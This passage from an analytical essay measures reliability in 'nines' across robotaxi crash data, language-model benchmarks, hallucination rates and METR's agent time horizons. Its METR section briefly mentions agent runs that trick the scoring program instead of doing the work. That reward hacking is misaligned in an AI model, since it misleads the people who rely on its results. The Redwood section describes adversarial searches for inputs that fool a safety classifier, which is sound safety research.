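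Cruise's progress slowed from seven months per tenfold cut in disengagements to nearly four years. A long tail of rare causes would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the first and last figures are based on so few events. A low disengagement rate also did not mean that the product was ready, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Both companies had dismissed the measure before then. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quotes Waymo's view that disengagements give no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Cruise's founder called it a "myth" that they show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Companies have an interest in avoiding a public ranking, but independent observers had similar doubts. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements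 a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by IEEE Spectrum, wanted to know whether Waymo's cars could have pulled over safely by themselves when the software gave up control.

California has now ended its series of disengagement reports. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave it no "meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The replacement rules, announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The new data should be more informative, but it can't be used to extend the old series.

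The same rules require at least 50,000 test miles in an ordinary car with a safety driver, and at least another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to run a commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than once per 17,000 miles. Human drivers crash far less often than that, so the department has to rely mainly on the company's other evidence.

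### Tesla owners' records

Tesla sells a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and navigates while the owner supervises. A volunteer website, Tesla FSD Tracker, combines surveys with data from two apps to estimate how far each software version drives between disengagements.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used these records to compare driving with other tasks. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* describes the conversion:

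1. Leave out software versions with few recorded city or highway miles, and weight the two kinds of road equally.
2. Convert miles to driving time, assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.
3. Treat an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.
4. Multiply the average time between disengagements by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

The last step assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a disengagement in the next minute is the same however long the car has been driving. If the average time between disengagements is *k*, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is e^(−t/k), which equals one half when *t* is 0.69*k*. For example, if a version averages 400 miles between disengagements and half of those miles are in cities, *k* is ten hours at METR's assumed speeds and the time horizon is 6.9 hours.

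METR found that Tesla's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement, or one more nine of reliability, takes 3.32 doublings, or about 66 months (5.5 years). The assumed speeds and the factor of 0.69 don't affect the doubling time, because they multiply every version's result by the same amount.

Driver behavior is a bigger problem. METR notes that people may use FSD only where they know it works. That inflates the miles between disengagements, but it distorts the measured rate of improvement only if drivers' habits change. The data will understate progress if owners try harder roads as the software improves, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the junctions where it fails. METR weights city and highway miles equally, which corrects only for changes in the mix of the two. METR also counts all disengagements, including those by owners who were impatient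 with a slow turn, so critical disengagements may have fallen at a different rate.

More recent crash reports suggest the opposite. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) counted 414 airbag crashes off the highway with Tesla's driver assistance active in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on the year before. Highway crashes rose 160% to 536. He calculates that crashes grew faster than miles driven. However, city driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software hadn't changed. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and these crashes also depend on how attentively owners supervise, but the reports are a reason to check METR's trend before extending it.

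### Two paces at one company

Karpathy recalls a gain of two or three nines in five years, which is two to three times as fast as METR's pace, though both could be true. At METR's pace, five years would bring three doublings, or an eightfold improvement, while three nines would be a thousandfold improvement.

The two estimates cover different stages of Tesla's development. Karpathy joined in 2017, when the software could barely drive in a city, while owners' records begin after Tesla released city driving to customers in late 2020. If the causes of failure have a long tail, the earlier tenfold cuts in errors come much faster, as they seem to have at Cruise.

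Karpathy's figure and an owner's tally may also count different things. Karpathy gave no unit, and engineers often track one function at a time, such as stopping at red lights, whereas an owner's tally includes every failure on a drive. A team could cut the failures of each function it works on a hundredfold while the car as a whole improved much less, because most of the remaining disengagements would come from functions nobody had worked on yet.

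If both estimates are right, each further nine of reliability has been taking Tesla longer. That would be evidence against the view that every nine takes equal time, and against equal work per nine unless Tesla also cut its effort. But one estimate comes from memory and the other from a trend fitted to volunteers' data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### The human baseline

Crash rates have an advantage over disengagements because they can be compared with the rates of human drivers. According to figures cited by Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one crash per 540,000 miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in a recorded crash once per 304,000 miles. This per-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with robotaxi crash rates, because robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes.

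The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 60% of human drivers' crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to police. Robotaxi companies, however, have to report even light contact.

The human baseline also varies by place. Human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing a San Francisco fleet with a national average would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

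### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo's lead in nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
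| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.3 |

Waymo chose the methods, but it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and releases the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations. The first two rows are based on many crashes. The last row is less certain because the 95% reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

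The reported trend in serious crashes is also based on very few crashes. The reduction was 92% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million in Waymo (2026), and 95% at 271 million. At the current human rate, each percentage implies about three Waymo crashes, so the improvement would come from driving 100 million more miles with hardly any further serious crashes. That is a good sign, but Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so the 95% figure may fall.

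Waymo has gained no nines relative to human drivers on injury crashes of all kinds. Its 2023 analysis of its first 7.1 million driverless miles found 85% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 82% at 170 million miles and has stayed there, with the total distance now 38 times that of the first analysis.

This could have happened even if the software kept improving, because Waymo has refined its human benchmark since 2023 and the mix of cities has changed. Its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, so a larger share of driving in Los Angeles lowers the average reduction. Most of that difference comes from the human crash rates, since Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles.

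Crashes that a careful driver can't prevent also put a floor under the rate. The table compares types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
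| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions. The data do not show whether the Waymo hit someone or was hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews serious cases individually and attributes many to other drivers; in two of them, nobody touched the Waymo. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the rear-end ones, its injury-crash rate would only halve, a gain of 0.3 nines.

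Insurance claims come closer to isolating crashes that are Waymo's fault. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

### Improvement per mile driven

Failures recorded at two mileages are enough to estimate the slope used in reliability-growth models, which is usually between 0.3 and 0.6 for hardware. The table gives rough slopes from Waymo's figures.

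| Failure | Growth in total miles | Change in failures per mile | Slope | Total miles needed for one more nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California disengagements, 2016–2018 | 5-fold | fell 2.1-fold | 0.47 | 130 times as many |
| Property damage claims, relative to people | 6.6-fold | fell 2-fold | 0.37 | about 500 times |
| Injury crashes, relative to people | 38-fold | rose 1.2-fold | −0.05 | no finite number |

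The first two slopes fall within the usual range, but each comes from only two points. The disengagement slope counts only the miles Waymo drove in California from 2016. If its cars had already driven another million relevant miles by then, the slope would be 1.1, and a tenfold cut in errors would take only eight times the miles. Waymo drove nearly two million miles in 2017, most of them outside California, so the omitted miles are a real source of uncertainty. The estimate from insurance claims avoids that problem, but the first study included few claims.

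At a slope of 0.37, the next tenfold cut in errors would require Waymo to go from 25 million miles to about 13 billion, which would take more than 60 years at four million miles a week. Waymo could reach that level of reliability sooner by expanding its fleet, simulating more driving or finding a better method, but a power law in road miles doesn't account for simulation or better methods.

### Tesla's robotaxis

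Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. The cars had 14 reported crashes in the first eight months (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that they had covered 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles, and calculated that they crashed about eight times as often as human drivers.

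That comparison uses the human rate per crash, one per 500,000 miles. With the rate per vehicle, the ratio falls to about five, and allowing for unreported human crashes would reduce it further. Raw counts are misleading for Waymo too, because most of its reported crashes are minor contact that a human driver might never report to the police. Electrek counted 1,267 reported crashes in 125 million miles, or one per 98,600, which would make Waymo about three times worse than the average driver despite its low injury rate.

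Tesla began running robotaxis without human monitors in January 2026. In July it announced that they had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla didn't define "notable". Even if it meant any crash that police would record, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 127,000 miles, which doesn't rule out a crash rate twice the average driver's.

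By 18 October the total was 3.1 million miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports Tesla's claims of no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla also estimated how many such crashes human drivers would have caused over the same distance, so the rule of three can show how much evidence each zero provides.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Highest Tesla rate consistent with zero |
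| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 33% of the human rate |
| Airbag crash | 4.1 | 73% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 580% |

If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is fair, its data are meaningful evidence that the cars have a lower injury rate than people on the roads where they operate. The data provide almost no evidence about safety for pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla counts injuries only from crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo includes such crashes regardless of fault, so the two companies' injury rates aren't comparable.

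Federal crash reports include minor incidents and cars with monitors. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 such reports by November 2026, up from 22 in July. The median speed just before the crash was one mile per hour. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives the highest speed as 29 miles per hour and reports that the service mostly stays within limited areas and off highways.

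In December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles. Dividing that by the 43 crash reports gives one per 233,000 miles, four times better than in early 2026. That would be a very fast pace, a tenfold improvement about every year and a half. But Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the total includes supervised driving or tests before the service opened. If the miles and the crashes cover different driving, the calculation is meaningless.

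### Proving that cars kill fewer people

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe car takes a long time to prove itself. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet with no deaths, the rule of three gives the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

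3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before release by test driving alone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles.

Ten years later, Waymo has reached the required 275 million miles by carrying passengers. It had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, which left about a week of driving to go. Tesla's 3.1 million miles without a monitor in October were about 1% of the requirement.

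Driving the required distance shows that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national rate only if nobody has died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries in its reports, and says it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths in its areas. The national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor standard for city taxis. And the calculation assumes that one system drove all the miles, but Waymo has updated its hardware and software many times.

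Simulation offers a quicker but less direct check. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software can avoid many crashes caused by human mistakes, but replaying human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

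### Rare events, restricted areas and remote help

Waymo's fleet encounters unusual situations far more often than any person. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. At four million miles a week, the fleet encounters an event that a typical driver sees once in a lifetime four or five times a week. This helps its engineers find rare causes of failure, but an event that occurs once in 500 million miles would still take more than two years to appear.

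Some of these events are hard to plan for. Understanding AI described a case in which a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles per hour and got out. The car braked hard but still ran over his foot at four miles per hour. Stopping is usually the safe response to something unexpected, but here it kept the car on his foot for more than eight minutes.

Companies avoid many rare events by choosing where to drive. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, and none of its established cities gets much snow. These limits are sensible, but they mean that the measured reliability applies only to selected roads. Each expansion is a distribution shift that can make the cars less reliable, much as a new vehicle raised Waymo's disengagement rate in 2021.

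Remote workers also still help robotaxis, so a robotaxi's crash rate reflects the performance of both the software and the remote staff. In a confusing situation, a Waymo car can contact a remote worker for information, such as which lane is open. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning. Tesla workers can take control of a car remotely, and Motorhead found five crash reports in which they had intervened.

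A robotaxi has one level of reliability for safety and another for driving without human help. If it asks for help once every 1,000 miles and injures someone once every million, it has six nines per mile for safety but only three for driving without help. Passengers care mostly about safety, while the frequency of help requests determines how many staff the company needs. Waymo publishes detailed safety data but not how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly that rate is falling.

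### Human reliability per decision

alyssavance's post, *Humans are very reliable agents*, used driving to show how far machine learning had to go. It took one death per 100 million miles and assumed 100 decisions per mile, or one every 1.2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. That gives one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. The post writes this as 99.999999999%, which has 11 nines, one too many. The correct figure is 99.99999999%, or ten.

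The slip makes little difference because the number of decisions per mile is itself a guess. Assuming ten per mile would give nine nines. The definition of failure matters much more, as the table shows. It uses the same assumption of 100 decisions per mile and the crash rates from Waymo's cities.

| Failure | Human drivers, nines per decision | Waymo, nines per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any reported injury | 7.4 | 8.2 |
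| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Death (national rate) | 10 | not known |

alyssavance concluded that people were about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model, one that produced acceptable text 99.997% of the time. But that compares all of the model's errors with only the human errors that killed someone. People often misjudge a gap or miss a sign, and usually nothing happens, because they correct themselves, another driver reacts or the road is empty.

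Self-driving cars can also tolerate some errors by their neural networks, and Waymo's safety record is much better than the accuracy of image classifiers would suggest. Through backups and repeated looks at the same object, engineers can reduce the whole car's failure rate by a larger factor than each network's error rate. This is one reason the pace of improvement on image tests doesn't predict the pace for cars.

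## Language models on single questions

Language models are general systems, and their reliability varies with what people ask them. A model that almost never gets a simple sum wrong may often be wrong about an obscure court case. Nines are easiest to count on single questions with one right answer, but even there, faulty questions make the count less accurate. In several well-known tests, the share of faulty questions is higher than the share that leading models get wrong.

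### Old tests with the faulty questions removed

Developers tend to abandon a test once models score 90–95% on it, and to blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was justified. They sampled questions from 15 older tests of basic skills such as arithmetic, logic and reading, and gave each question to several language models. A person inspected every question that any model missed. The researchers removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one in which ten cattle stalls later become twenty, and corrected wrong answers in the key. They call the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks.

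| Test | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Apparent errors due to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Reading comprehension (HotpotQA) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

In eight of the 14 text-only tests, flaws in the test accounted for more than half of the apparent errors. The rest were real, and some were surprisingly basic. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen.

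Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked out correctly that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 was already a whole number. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

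The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, got 13 of the 2,752 cleaned text questions wrong, which is a reliability of 2.3 nines. On the maths questions alone it got three of 1,236 wrong, or 2.6 nines. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better, but these tests are too small to show by how much. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions would show only that a model's error rate is below about 1.1%.

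### Measuring rare errors

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues overcame the shortage of questions by turning school maths problems into templates. In one template, several smaller fish are attached to a larger one, and the model must work out their combined length as a percentage of the larger fish's length. Changing the names and numbers produces about 100,000 versions. The researchers made nine templates and tested three fairly small models on them.

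They took a majority vote of up to 24 answers to each question and counted a tie as a failure. Voting removes many one-off mistakes, so the error rates below are probably lower than those for single answers.

Even with unlimited questions, measuring a very low error rate takes a huge number of trials. If the true rate is *p* and a tester runs *n* trials, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). To measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, the tester needs

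n ≈ p/ε² = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (10⁻⁶)² = 10 million trials.

Those trials would produce about 100 failures, and that number would typically vary by about ten due to chance. Showing only that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes far fewer trials, about 300,000 without a failure.

Kim and colleagues found a shortcut because the failures clustered on a few inputs. On a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On a third, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, came when a recipe's ratio included one cup of water. The model then converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

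The shortcut is importance sampling, which means testing the risky inputs more often and then correcting for having done so. It has four steps:

1. Draw every name and number with equal probability, and record which questions the model gets wrong.
2. Make the values that appear in those questions more likely, and draw again. The researchers did this for ten rounds and moved only a tenth of the way each time, so that a few chance failures would not mislead the search.
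3. Mix some of the original equal sampling back in, so that every question keeps a reasonable chance of appearing.
4. Draw the test questions from this new mixture. Count each failure as P/Q of a failure, where P is the question's probability under equal sampling and Q is its probability in the mixture. Divide the total by the number of questions drawn.

Suppose a number in a template can take 1,000 values, and the model fails 10% of the time on one of them and never on the others. Its true error rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary questions would produce about one failure. If the tester uses the bad value in half of the questions, the same number of questions produces about 500 failures. Each failure is weighted by (1/1,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/500, which gives the true rate of one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the rate instead of 100%. Sampling all values equally would take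 about five million questions to reach the same precision.

The table shows some of the measured error rates, all for votes of 16 answers.

| Model | Template | Error rate per question | Nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | fish | 0.0254% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | fish | 0.0328% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | fish | 0.0614% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | its hardest reported template | 2.59% | 1.6 |

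An ordinary test of a few hundred questions could not distinguish the first three rows, although Qwen's model fails 2.4 times as often as OpenAI's. The difference between templates is much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 1.9 fewer nines on one kind of school maths problem than on another, so a single count of nines for "school maths" would mean very little.

Some models had no failures on some templates. The researchers put the error rate in those cases below 0.00053%, which is better than five nines. This is probably the strongest evidence that a language model can reach that level on any task, though it covers only a narrow kind of question and the models used voting. The researchers drew the votes from a stored pool of answers, so the million trials behind each limit were not fully independent.

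The largest reduction in trials was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with the area of 35, where importance sampling needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling for an equally precise result. The next-largest reduction for any other combination of model and template was 17-fold, and several were less than twofold. With four answers per vote instead of 16, the 156-fold reduction almost disappeared because random slips made up more of the failures. Each trial includes all the answers in one vote, so ten million trials with 16 answers per vote would require 160 million answers.

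The search works only when failures cluster, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tried it on the largest models. For a bigger model, they cite OpenAI's own safety tests, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time, or about 3.3 nines. At that rate, a million queries would produce more than 500 violations.

Clustering also affects how much work the next nine takes. If a developer could fix the most common cause of failure on each of the three templates with clustered failures, errors there would fall five- to sevenfold, a gain of 0.7 to 0.9 nines from one repair per template. But the weak spots differed between templates, and a general system has to handle an enormous variety of questions. It could therefore still have many rare causes of failure, with each repair helping on only a tiny share of questions.

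### Redwood's injury filter

Researchers were trying to reach very low failure rates with language models well before these measurements. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. One model wrote the sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury.

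The team tried to improve the classifier with adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training the model on them. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

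The researchers then tested the classifier on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed two of them, an error rate of 0.08%, or 3.1 nines. Dividing the same two misses by all 100,033 passages gives 4.7 nines. The 99.997% that alyssavance compared with human drivers was probably calculated the second way. That method makes the system look much more reliable, because about 98% of the passages had no injury to miss.

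This low error rate came mainly from a very strict threshold, which made every version of the classifier reject about a quarter of the harmless passages. Adversarial training did not produce it, since the original classifier also missed two. Rejecting harmless passages did little harm in this task, because the first model could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues say such a strict threshold may not work as well for other kinds of open-ended writing.

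The training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. These times can't be converted into nines because they depend on who is searching and how. The researchers found failures that were more blatant than those the contractors found, including direct descriptions of injuries.

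Measurement was the other limit. After people had labelled 100,000 passages, the best classifier had two misses and the worst had three. With two misses in 2,447 injurious passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence. Showing three nines would take 3,000 injurious passages without a miss, and because only one passage in 41 was injurious, people would have to label about 123,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing methods for estimating the probability of rare events, and Kim and colleagues later did so for maths questions, where software can check the answers.

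### Questions of fact

Language models are much less reliable on obscure facts than on school maths. They often give a confident wrong answer, known as a hallucination, instead of saying that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer.

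Models can't look anything up during the test and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

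hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. This rate describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. The share of all questions it answered wrongly, 10%, is closer to an ordinary error rate.

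Accuracy and hallucination rate can rank the same models differently. In the first results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of them. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22%. Which model is more reliable depends on whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

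A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The test's main score therefore adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the first 36 models.

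### Successive models from one developer

In autumn 2026, hallucination rates among leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The low figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the company measured the high one in November. The table compares some models from three developers over about a year. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its accuracy of 36% and its score of 4.8.

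| Developer | Model | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | 81% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | about 49% |
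| | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |

None of the three companies' hallucination rates has fallen steadily. OpenAI's rose, nearly halved and rose again, and Google's fell 22-fold and then almost tripled with the next model. Anthropic's latest model has about the same rate as its model from a year earlier. The easiest questions were removed from the test in October 2026, but that should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, which excludes questions the model answered correctly.

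Such large jumps make more sense if the hallucination rate depends heavily on how willing a model is to say that it doesn't know, which training can change quickly, than if developers are filling gaps in the model's knowledge one at a time. Knowledge can also improve at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four percentage points higher.

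The share of all questions answered wrongly shows a more regular pattern. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a score of 13 for that model and an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above the previous best, so about 40% of its answers were wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply about 5%. Google therefore gained roughly 0.9 nines in 11 months. Anthropic's share fell from 31% to about 17%, or 0.26 nines, because its newer model answers more questions correctly, though when it lacks the right answer it is just as likely to give a wrong one instead of declining. At those rates, a tenfold cut would take Google about a year and Anthropic three and a half years, but each estimate comes from only two models.

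OpenAI's results on the cleaned tests of basic skills were just as uneven. GPT-4o's August 2024 version got 65 of the 2,752 text questions wrong, and o1 got 13 wrong in December, a gain of 0.7 nines in four months. A trend fitted to those two models would have predicted fewer than 13 errors for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released the next month, but it got 62 wrong, 35 of them in a single reading test. Developers also release models to cut costs or improve other skills, so a newer model can be less reliable on questions that an older one almost always got right.

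## AI agents on long software tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one piece of software, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result, so its success rate depends on how long the task is. METR therefore measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. METR also applied this measure to Tesla's software. METR's chart of time horizons has become the most widely cited measure of progress in agents, but converting time horizons into nines requires an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

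### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used until autumn 2026, which has four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. The suite had 228 of them in 2026.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
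3. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers then check for runs that tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p/(1−p)) = β × log₂(T₅₀/t)

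The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its original tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of ln(4), or 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

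A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the work between them. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would probably have finished sooner.

### The trend since March 2025

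The first results came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and later estimates put the doubling time at less than seven months.

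| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months |

Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one old version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the enlarged one, about a fifth shorter.

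The latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026), gives public models horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is close to the reported pace, given that the tasks changed in between.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

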